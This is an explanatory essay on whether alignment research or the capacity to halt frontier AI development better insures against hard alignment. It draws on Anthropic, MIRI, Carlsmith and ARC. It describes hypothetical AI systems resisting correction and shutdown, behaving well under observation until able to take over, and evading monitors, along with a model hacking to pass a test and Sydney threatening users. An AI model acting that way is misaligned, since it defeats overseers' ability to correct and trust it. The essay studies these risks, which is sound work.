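# Research or the Capacity to Halt AI Development as Insurance Against Hard Alignment

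## What it means to insure against hard alignment

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. That last condition causes most of the difficulty. Developers can correct a weak system by watching what it does and retraining it, but if a system outdoes them at science or planning, they may be unable to tell its good actions from its bad ones. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to chess in its strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, while a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's.

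Nobody knows how hard it will be to align AI systems far more capable than today's. In an easy world, the methods that developers already have, or will probably find in time, are enough. In a hard world, those methods fail on highly capable AI. Companies, governments and philanthropic funders that give the hard world some weight can hedge by paying now for things mainly because they would help in that world. The two main candidates are research on the alignment problem and the capacity to halt development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems anyone is building.

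### Three scenarios from 2023

Anthropic's statement of 8 March 2023 is a useful early example of a developer planning for alignment to be either easy or hard. The company took no strong view on how difficult it would be to make AI safe and divided the possibilities into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, techniques that existed in 2023 are already largely sufficient. Anthropic named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and its own Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles. The main remaining dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because people cannot dictate values to a system broadly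 more capable than they are. Anthropic concluded that in this case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems."

In a pessimistic scenario, where safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, Anthropic said its job would be to collect as much evidence of this as possible and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could act to prevent the development of dangerous systems. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it said, the right response would be to focus on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. It warned that the signs of a bad scenario might come suddenly and be hard to spot, so developers should assume they may be in one until they have sufficient evidence to the contrary.

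The optimistic scenario is an easy world, and the pessimistic and near-pessimistic scenarios are hard ones. The near-pessimistic scenario matters more to hedging than its brief mention suggests. If alignment is unsolvable, research can do little except prove it, and only stopping helps. If alignment is solvable but slow, research could find a solution, provided someone secures enough time. Most of the argument about hedges concerns this second kind of hard world, and people who disagree about the hedges often disagree first about which kind to expect.

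Anthropic's 2023 plan also relied on governments and other developers, because an alarm helps only if they can act on it. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He still promised that Anthropic would stop in the pessimistic case, if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic would find out in time.

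### Why someone who expects an easy world might still pay

People buy fire insurance for houses they expect never to burn. The reasoning carries over in a simple form. Let *p* be the probability of a hard world, *r* the amount by which a hedge lowers the chance of catastrophe if the world is hard, and *L* the loss that a catastrophe would bring. The hedge is worth its cost *c* when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

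Suppose someone puts the probability of a hard world, *p*, at 10%, and thinks some hedge would lower the chance of catastrophe in that world by five percentage points, *r*. The hedge then lowers the overall risk by half a point. In a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses 0.1% a year as a rough figure for the risk of existential catastrophe from everything other than AI. On that figure, half a point equals five years of risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and all other non-AI sources. These values of *p* and *r* are invented, and people fiercely dispute both, but their product is negligible only if *p* is very small or the hedge is nearly useless.

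The probability of a hard world, *p*, can be irrelevant to the choice between two hedges. If research and halting capacity cost the same and each helps only in a hard world, *p* and *L* cancel out of the comparison. Someone who puts *p* at 5% should then agree with someone who puts it at 60% about which hedge to buy first, though they will differ on how much to spend.

Actual hedges also have effects in easy worlds, so *p* matters again. Alignment research tends to be useful there, and Anthropic has observed that alignment techniques are often commercially useful. That usefulness makes some people suspicious of the research, and Anthropic mentions a running debate over whether human-feedback training, which made chatbots more valuable, "really" was safety research. The capacity to halt AI development could do harm in an easy world if someone used it to hold back safe and beneficial systems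 for years. The less likely someone thinks a hard world is, the more weight they should give these side effects.

A hedge against hard alignment has to lower the chance that humanity loses control of its future, because nobody could compensate humanity for that loss. The word "insurance" is misleading in this one respect, since an insurer pays after the loss. The hedge is more like a sprinkler system, which has to be in place before the fire starts.

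### Research as a hedge

Much alignment research is ordinary engineering for current systems, and it would go ahead even if nobody expected alignment to be hard, because developers want models that follow instructions. The research that works as a hedge is the part whose results would still hold for far more capable systems. The clearest example is theory, meaning mathematical or conceptual work on what goals a learning system will develop and how a weaker overseer could check a stronger agent.

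Anthropic's chess comparison helps explain the appeal of alignment theory. A novice generally cannot judge a grandmaster's moves, but a novice who has learned the drawing method for a simple endgame can use it to hold a grandmaster to a draw, because the result depends on the position, not on the opponent's strength. Alignment theorists hope for similar results, with premises that stay true as AI capability rises. Experiments on current models cannot guarantee this. Anthropic wrote that even fully solving the problems of contemporary systems would not justify assuming that future problems can be solved the same way, since some may appear only once systems can understand their own situation and deceive people successfully.

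Anthropic nonetheless put most of its effort into experiments, and its reasons are the standard case against relying on theory. The space of possible systems and failures is too large to explore "from the armchair alone", so theorists risk fixing on problems that never arise and missing large ones that do. A proof about an idealised agent is worth little if the real system does not satisfy its assumptions. Anthropic also argued that researchers can make little progress on some of the gravest problems without access to near-human-level systems. This makes the experimental programme an awkward hedge, because it needs somebody to build the systems whose danger is in question. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off.

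### Halting capacity as a hedge

Halting capacity consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop or slow frontier AI development. Technical proposals usually start with compute, the processing power that AI uses. Carlsmith notes that frontier work currently depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something physical to monitor and control. Domestic rules could forbid a developer to proceed until a neutral third party certifies its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. An agreement between countries would need verification, meaning checks that let each party confirm that the others are complying. A common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

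Any single company can already stop its own work. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of doing so. A company with a lead can use it to work on safety, but only until the lead runs out. Or it can drop out of the race and fall behind, but the companies still racing will continue to pose the risk. Halting capacity therefore mostly means the ability to stop many developers together.

Building this capacity and using it are separate decisions. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", by which he means giving societies the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. A government could install inspectors and chip-tracking rules and never order anyone to stop. Restraining development would postpone the benefits of safe and very capable AI, even if everyone complied. Carlsmith roughly estimates this loss. About 0.75% of living people die each year, and other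 existential risks run at perhaps 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two losses one counts. He thinks the early years of delay would easily reduce the risk by enough, but is less sure about decades. People also dispute whether the capacity has serious drawbacks even while it is unused.

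Public arguments often treat the two decisions as one. When Amodei calls pausing infeasible and undesirable, his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument against some developers pausing while others continue. In the reply already mentioned, thezvi asks him whether a pause that bound all relevant parties would be desirable. Someone could answer no for now and still want the capacity to pause to exist.

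A halt is the use of the capacity to stop frontier development. A pause is a halt meant to end at a set time or on a set condition, such as a safety test passed. Pacing slows development without stopping it. Amodei (2026) argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to slow the improvement of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and expected that progress would "still seem fast". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction.

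Daniel Eth, an AI safety commentator whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car, at least unless the driver can turn it off. Pacing, he adds, includes keeping the brakes in working order. On this reading, a person can favour pacing and oppose a halt today while still wanting the capacity to halt. Pacing and halting would also share some tools, since an authority able to verify that no developer exceeds a capability limit could impose a halt by not raising that limit.

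### Four outcomes in a hard world

Suppose now that the world is hard. What happens depends on whether research succeeds anyway and on whether a halt is available.

| In a hard world | Halt available | No halt available |
|---|---|---|
| **Research succeeds** | Authorities can hold development back until every frontier developer uses the new methods. The price is delay. | The methods must arrive before the dangerous systems do, and every frontier developer must adopt them, the least careful included. |
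| **Research fails** | People avoid the catastrophe for as long as the halt lasts, and go without very capable AI. | Somebody builds systems that nobody can control, and catastrophe is the likely result. |

Carlsmith writes that in worlds where survival requires a halt and nobody can call one, the position of those who oppose restraint amounts to "our plan is to die". Research and the capacity to halt offer different ways out. Research alone makes safety possible, but safety still depends on good timing and wide adoption. Halting without that research protects against this danger only while the halt is maintained, and there is no natural point at which it can safely end.

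The four outcomes are not equally likely, and the two hedges affect each other's chances. In a hard world, by definition, the methods likely to be found in time fall short. Research can succeed there only if an unlikely approach works or a halt gives researchers more time. The capacity to halt also does nothing until someone decides to use it, and the warning signs that would justify that decision may be faint.

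### Late 2026

The question is pressing now because AI is doing a growing share of the work of building better AI, which may shorten the time left to prepare either hedge. The research organisation METR studied this effect at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remain in control. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment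 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators also saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The worry is that this acceleration will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Some developers have already delayed work on their strongest models to catch up on safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a pause in September.

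People who take seriously the possibility that alignment is hard have reached four different conclusions about how to prepare. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than most, holds that research will not succeed in time and that only an internationally enforced halt would help. Others think research is the better insurance because its results remain available even if no government ever agrees to a halt. Carlsmith is among those who think both are needed, because research takes time that only restraint can provide, and restraint without research would not produce a solution. Others oppose building the capacity to halt at all, because if alignment proves easy, it will have caused delay and concentrated power for no benefit.

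## The case that only stopping helps

MIRI spent most of its history doing alignment research, but now works mainly to persuade governments to halt AI development. Its argument concerns superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

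### MIRI's argument

*The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its views, starts from the claim that developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they want it to have. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a modern system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals by hand, and a system can behave well in training for many different reasons. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up caring about things that used to go along with that, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than about the genes themselves. Once they could make junk food, eating what they wanted no longer reliably helped them pass on their genes. MIRI expects AI systems to acquire similar stand-ins for the goals their developers intended.

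The wrong goals would be dangerous because a system that can complete long, complicated tasks has to keep finding ways around obstacles. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. People who try to switch off or retrain a system are obstacles too, and resources and influence help with almost any goal. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would, without any malice, resist correction and take resources that humans need to live.

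MIRI also argues that developers will not get a second attempt. Developers make today's chatbots behave by studying their failures and trying again, which is impossible if a failure kills everyone. MIRI considers tests on systems that have no way to take over a poor substitute, because a system with bad goals could act nicely until it had a real opportunity. It compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know they are being watched.

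MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he illustrates it with the history of neural networks. For decades, researchers built most networks with the sigmoid, a complicated mathematical function that passed training signals badly through many layers. A much simpler function works far better, but researchers took decades to find and widely adopt it. Yudkowsky fears that when researchers first face a superintelligence, their alignment methods will be only the equivalent of sigmoids.

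The next claim is that research is nowhere near a solution and that money would not quickly change this. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could "correctly identify solutions that won't kill us", for institutional as much as scientific reasons. The programme would have to find the few experts who can tell a good proposal from a fatal one, among many people with strong incentives to exaggerate, and give them the authority to reject every proposal if none was good enough. MIRI thinks there are too few such experts, and that aligning a superintelligence could take "multiple generations of researchers".

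Finally, MIRI thinks that partial progress would not be enough if alignment is hard. A careful company may discover that its system is dangerous and stop, but this "does nothing to prevent other, incautious projects from storming ahead". Some partial progress could backfire. If developers use a tool that detects dangerous thoughts to reject systems during training, they may end up with systems whose dangerous thoughts the tool misses. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide halt on progress toward superintelligence until somebody can align one. It does not think rules in the United States and a few allied countries would be enough.

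### How MIRI turned from research to a halt

MIRI's own record is part of its evidence that research is too slow. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner or goal-seeking system would behave. One of its papers was on corrigibility, which means cooperating when people try to correct or shut down a system. MIRI's researchers looked for goals that would make an AI system shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The system would also have to build this behaviour into any new systems it created. Another paper gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2017 MIRI began a separate, more engineering-heavy programme, and by late 2020 its leaders thought this programme had largely failed.

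In 2023, MIRI's hope for a technical solution fell further, and policymakers and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. MIRI announced a new strategy early the next year. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so because it had become "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time" and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful that governments would agree to hold back frontier development for a very long time. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that without an international government effort to suspend frontier research, "an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely".

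The words "relatively speaking" matter because MIRI's leaders thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed. They chose it because every other plan they knew of looked worse. One staff member dissented in a note to the strategy statement, arguing that MIRI was still better at research and should turn to technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In the newsletter *MIRI updates*, MIRI praised the quality of the team's work but said that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up the team, were "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders considered keeping the researchers as an independent group under its legal umbrella, with separate funding, but decided against it. That August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI,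 Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision process and the search for money had used up much of his research time that year. MIRI's shift towards seeking a halt therefore set back some research, at least for a while.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is more qualified than the title. In a passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Both conditions describe the state of research, so enough research could in principle remove them. They want a halt because they do not expect this to happen before somebody builds one.

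MIRI still does some alignment research, but on its *Research* page it calls alignment "a fairly small part of our activities". Most of its newer research is about how to halt dangerous AI development, and includes a draft international agreement to do so.

### Four ways the world might respond

A halt is the only adequate response only if governments' other options are inadequate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four scenarios. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team and wrote for that team, not for MIRI as a whole. In April 2026, MIRI restated their analysis for a wider audience in its *Summary*.

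The scenarios differ in who controls AI development and how. Barnett and Scher rate each one on four risks: loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity; misuse, in which malicious or reckless people use AI to cause a catastrophe; war between great powers; and lock-in, in which the world gets stuck in harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
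|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Countries jointly build the means to stop AI development, and probably use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| **US National Project** | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | Governments mostly leave decisions to AI companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

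The US National Project would follow the example of the Manhattan Project. Its supporters hope that the United States could reach superintelligence first and use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. Barnett and Scher list seven ways for this to fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, technical limits, misalignment, failure to turn AI into decisive power, and abuse of that power at home. The project has to avoid all seven. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each, it would succeed about 48% of the time.

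Misalignment is the failure that matters most to MIRI. In the 2026 restatement, it argues that even if the United States won the race, the AI systems would "immediately or eventually end up with the power". Barnett and Scher see some use in a US government project to win the race, because it would leave fewer developers to coordinate. That could simplify a halt if the government decided that its own plan was too dangerous.

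Of the approaches, Light-Touch is closest to how things were in April 2026, and the easiest, because governments need to do little. Barnett and Scher do not expect it to last, because governments will want more control once private systems can affect national security. They also expect companies to release highly capable systems openly, which would help terrorists make biological weapons. They doubt that better defensive technology will keep up, as supporters hope, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. MIRI's main objection in 2026 was that this approach does nothing about loss of control.

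Barnett and Scher give Threat of Sabotage a middling rating for loss of control, because the threats could keep AI systems weak. Countries would have to see each other's projects clearly and be able to stop them before anyone gained a decisive advantage. Their security would have to keep AI systems away from terrorists while leaving projects open to sabotage by rival governments. Barnett and Scher think maintaining this balance might take so much cooperation that the arrangement would eventually resemble an Off Switch. Until then, it could lead to war. Countries might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

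The Off Switch is MIRI's name for the capacity to halt AI development worldwide. MIRI would like governments to build it now, even if they do not yet agree that a halt is necessary. They could then use it after an AI disaster, or earlier, since a catastrophe may come without warning. MIRI imagines a short pause first, during which governments would set up a long moratorium. People could still use narrow AI systems for work such as medical research.

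The table favours the Off Switch and Halt partly because its ratings assume that each scenario has already come about. For somebody deciding where to put money or effort, the chance of getting a halt and the consequences of a failed attempt also matter. A failed attempt could leave the world in Light-Touch or Threat of Sabotage. Barnett and Scher say their most important assumptions are that countries can agree on a long halt and enforce it.

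The ratings also depend on alignment being hard. Barnett and Scher assume this and refer readers elsewhere for the arguments. If alignment is easy, a national project would be less dangerous, but developers could still rush and fail, a possibility Barnett and Scher include in their list of failures.

### Which premise counts against research

MIRI's argument could support the conclusion that research is worth little without a halt. It could also support the stronger conclusion that research adds nothing, so someone preparing for a world where alignment is hard should put everything into stopping.

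The difference is easier to see in symbols. In a hard world, let *h* be the chance that governments impose a halt that holds, and let *s* be the chance that research solves alignment in time if they do not. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*.

Suppose a pessimist who expects both approaches to fail puts *h* at 5% and *s* at 1% (these numbers are invented). Raising *h* by one percentage point then raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.99 points, and raising *s* by one point raises it by 0.95 points. The gains are nearly equal, although research starts with a much smaller chance of success. The pessimist therefore needs more than the expectation that research will fail to conclude that halting is the better hedge. They also have to think that extra effort would raise *s* by much less than it would raise *h*.

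Only MIRI's premise about the crash programme directly supports this. If even a large, well-funded effort could not find a solution and recognise it, extra effort would leave *s* near zero. MIRI's evidence for this premise is suggestive but thin. It cites OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, which the company announced in July 2023 and disbanded ten months later. According to *MIRI updates*, the team's co-leader Jan Leike said it had struggled to get the computing power it needed. This is good evidence that a company may deny such a programme the resources it needs, but it does not show that a properly funded one would fail. MIRI's own failures are stronger evidence, because its researchers worked on the right problem for years. Still, they were one small organisation pursuing a few approaches.

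The lack of a second attempt is not enough to rule out research, because developers would face the same difficulty after a halt. However long researchers worked, they would eventually have to switch on a superintelligence for the first time. MIRI writes that if nobody can test a theory without handing complete power to the system, "there's very little prospect that your theory will work in practice." If this held without exception, no halt could ever end safely.

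MIRI does not go that far. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he was not calling any of the difficulties impossible for human science, given 100 years and unlimited retries. A halt could provide the time but not the retries. This may help explain why he and Soares would prefer people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to smarter successors.

MIRI's plan for a halt also depends on research. Barnett and Scher would lift the halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. They expect this to take years or decades of focused effort and point out that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. They list alignment research among the ways to reduce catastrophic risk and concede that a halt is "not a complete strategy".

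Research also matters to the halt because no halt is certain to last. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If it collapsed, the world could survive only if researchers had already found a solution to alignment.

MIRI could accept all this and still spend little on research today. If a halt is going to last for generations, researchers can do most of the work after it begins, but nobody can arrange a halt after a superintelligence exists. This is the best argument for putting stopping first, but it depends on a long halt. A halt of two or three years would leave little time to train researchers, so the people who had already made progress would matter a great deal.

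Commenters on the LessWrong forum raised this problem when MIRI announced the departure of its agent foundations team. One asked why MIRI would not sponsor the research, given that the purpose of a pause is to use the extra time for something. Another proposed maximising the product of the delay and the rate at which researchers gain insights. By that measure, a year's delay in which nobody learned anything would be worthless. This commenter thought working solely on a pause made sense if the pause would be nearly complete and indefinite.

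Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders had lost hope in agent foundations in particular, but he still considered that research a net benefit to the world. He sorted projects by whether they concerned alignment and by whether they would be valuable without a pause or only with one, and said that MIRI was open to all four kinds. His reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that research adds nothing, and fits much better with a claim about how MIRI should use its own limited resources.

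### Critics who also expect alignment to be hard

Some critics of MIRI share its worry about alignment but disagree about how much that worry justifies. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who found the book's central claims overconfident and warned about the downsides of shutting development down. He still called the book "a much-needed missing piece" because he thinks people building AI are not paranoid enough. His position is reasonable for someone seeking insurance against hard alignment, who may want precautions that Yudkowsky and Soares would consider inadequate.

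Several replies dispute the step from "developers cannot test this safely" to "it will almost certainly fail". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes MIRI's core argument as the claim that developers train AI systems on tasks they can grade, in situations where the systems cannot cause a disaster, but cannot predict what the same systems will do once they are far more powerful. In an exchange in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant accepts that situations where mistakes kill people differ from situations where they do not, but thinks the two may be similar in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

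MIRI answers that the difference between these situations is what would change the system's behaviour. A machine that works in America is not waiting to reach Australia before it fails, but a system with the wrong goals might behave well until it has a chance to act on them. This is a serious reply if the system already has the wrong goals and can reason about its situation. It does not show that training produces such goals, and the case for that depends heavily on the comparison with evolution.

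The comparison with evolution is open to doubt. Modern AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to behave well, so they can already draw on human ideas about kindness and honesty. Early humans had no concept of spreading their genes, so evolution could not have made them care about it directly. This is some reason to expect training to work better than evolution did, though a system can understand a value without adopting it.

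The evolution analogy is also one of three points on which *Foom & Doom 2* disagrees with Yudkowsky. The paper predicts that technical alignment will be hard and doubts that using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems will work for the next generation of methods. But it is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how far an AI system's preferences will concern only outcomes in the world, and about how narrow a target developers have to hit. These differences could decide whether research is worth funding. If the target is wide enough, imperfect methods might hit it, and partial progress would have value.

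Carlsmith also disagrees with the book about how precisely developers have to hit that target. The eighth essay in his series, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, partly critiques one of the book's central arguments. He thinks developers may be able to control the motivations and options of increasingly powerful AI systems well enough to use the systems' labour safely, and some of that labour could go into alignment research. If this worked, researchers might do in a few years what MIRI expects to take generations, and *s* would be much higher than MIRI supposes.

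MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI systems to align a superintelligence, because it thinks a system able to do such complex work would already be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the related argument that companies must build better AI so that researchers have something realistic to study. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they reply that existing systems already provide enough material "to occupy researchers for decades". For example, nobody fully understands why Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened its users.

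Those who argue that only stopping helps describe the entire current approach to AI as a dead end for alignment, so the decades of work they have in mind would have to teach researchers something about intelligence in general. If that work would do so, researchers can begin it without waiting for a halt.

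## The case for research as the better insurance

People who put research first can accept most of what MIRI says about the danger and still disagree about where the next pound or hour should go. A halt needs the agreement of every government that could host a frontier developer, whereas a few people can produce a research result. Six authors wrote the main theoretical paper that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published in 2026, and they did not need any government's consent.

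Failed research also usually leaves more behind than failed treaty negotiations. If governments negotiate for years and never sign a treaty, developers carry on with whatever safety methods exist, and the negotiators have little to offer them. Researchers who miss their main goal usually still produce theorems, tools and trained colleagues. And if governments do impose a halt, somebody has to find a way to end it safely, so the research is needed anyway.

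A halt can have lasting benefits even if it ends. A pause that collapses after two years still gives researchers two years to work, and a government might keep its chip-tracking rules after a treaty lapses. Research results can also lose their value if the people who understand them leave the field or if AI systems don't fit the theory's assumptions. The argument that research lasts longer than a halt works best against a campaign that never achieves one.

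### Thinking before the emergency

The fullest recent version of the case is Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), in which he explains why he went back to run the organisation. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use those methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

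Christiano wants a different kind of method because the existing ones could all fail together. Many researchers adjust training in the hope that models will learn good habits. If very capable models end up pursuing whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details, these adjustments all fail for the same reason. Others monitor AI systems and limit what they can do, but that stops working once people can no longer recognise a malicious action even when somebody points it out.

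Christiano expects any delay to last "months or years rather than decades". Even after dramatic evidence of danger, he thinks the world probably could not postpone uncontrollable AI by four years. People would spend much of any delay dealing with immediate threats. AI systems could help with the research, but their conceptual work might be what he calls "slop", and people might not be able to check it quickly enough to rely on it. He concludes that later help will be valuable, but "not enough to make our preparation irrelevant".

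The best argument for putting stopping first is that researchers can do most of their work once a halt has begun. The answer to it depends on researchers being able to do something useful before they see how the methods fail. Christiano thinks they can, because the failure would probably not reveal anything conceptually new. In his view, a model that tries to hack a company to score well on a test and a model that tries to take over a government would be doing the same thing at different levels of ability. He also points out that his 2016 description of future AI, which combined large neural networks with memory, attention and reinforcement learning, still fits the systems of 2026. He is judging his own forecast, but that passage has held up well.

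Christiano argues against relying only on extra time, but he does not oppose getting it. He writes that buying time "could help quite a lot" and that he is not commenting on the value of preparing for longer delays. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he names coordination "not to build uncontrollable AI" as one way to avoid a takeover if existing methods fail. Yudkowsky and Soares, also theorists, go further and want a halt. Christiano also thinks most alignment work should aim at a scientific understanding of current systems, with only a little effort going to fundamentally new methods, including the theory he wants, as a hedge.

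### Predicting failures that nobody has seen

ARC wants to measure how often an AI system would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. Developers usually run a system on many inputs and count the results, which works badly for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and testers would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. Somebody who understood the system well enough to know about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three probabilities.

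ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a preliminary analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Someone relying on the sample would estimate that the average is near 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern would count those 100 outputs and leave its estimate for all other inputs at 0. Not generalising from tested inputs could be useful against a system that behaves well only because it recognises a test.

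The target result is a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every network design there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, along with an explanation of their structure that is not much longer than the weights themselves. If it may use as much computing as *N* runs of the network, its average squared error should be at most

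*σ*² / *N*,

where *σ*² is the variance of the network's output. This is the error that *N* random samples would give. ARC expects that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. The explanations would be for a computer to use, and people might not understand them at all.

In a more practical version of the conjecture, a program can also build the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training. If this worked for frontier systems, developers could estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never occurred in testing, then train the system to reduce that probability. The method would not depend on the system being weaker than its overseers, a property that insurance against hard alignment needs.

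The main result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their algorithm estimates the network's average output without running the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of values in each layer from the one before, until it reaches the output. It describes each distribution by its mean, variances and covariances and, where more accuracy is needed, by further numbers that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In wide random networks these departures are small, so the algorithm can leave out most of the further numbers.

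For networks of width *n* and fixed depth, the team proved that the algorithm reaches a typical error of *ε* in time proportional to *n*/*ε*², while sampling needs *n*²/*ε*². The proof holds only for small enough errors and a restricted class of networks, but experiments on a more common type gave similar results. On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it could also sometimes estimate, to within 30%, the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect. But in practice it often took longer than sampling, because the team had not optimised it for real hardware.

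The obstacle is training, which can create the kind of intricate structure that the algorithm ignores. ARC says the method would have to change to track it. ARC describes the result as part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, which would follow a network through training, to be much harder. Christiano wrote in the discussion of his essay that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". He said it would be a huge milestone to explain AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained models. One of these models has 432 weights, compared with trillions in frontier models.

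Critics doubt that the plan would produce safety even if the mathematics worked. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a limited explanation has to leave things out. A plan to deceive people later contributes nothing to a model's performance in training, so it is unclear what would force the explanation to include the plan while omitting thousands of other details irrelevant to that performance. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that ARC had much clearer answers than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones. Another critic, commenting on Christiano's essay, argued that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether an action serves what a person meant, because this also depends on the person and the situation. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, concedes that the organisation has spent very little time on what AI should be aligned to, and calls this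 the most neglected part of its agenda.

### Guarantees for agents that misunderstand the world

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme starts from a different problem. An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes before it understands its surroundings, and its regret is how much worse it does as a result than an agent that knew the best course from the start. Many classical guarantees of low regret assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent began with. This will rarely be true for an AI system in the real world, because the world is larger than the system and contains people and other AI systems that react to it.

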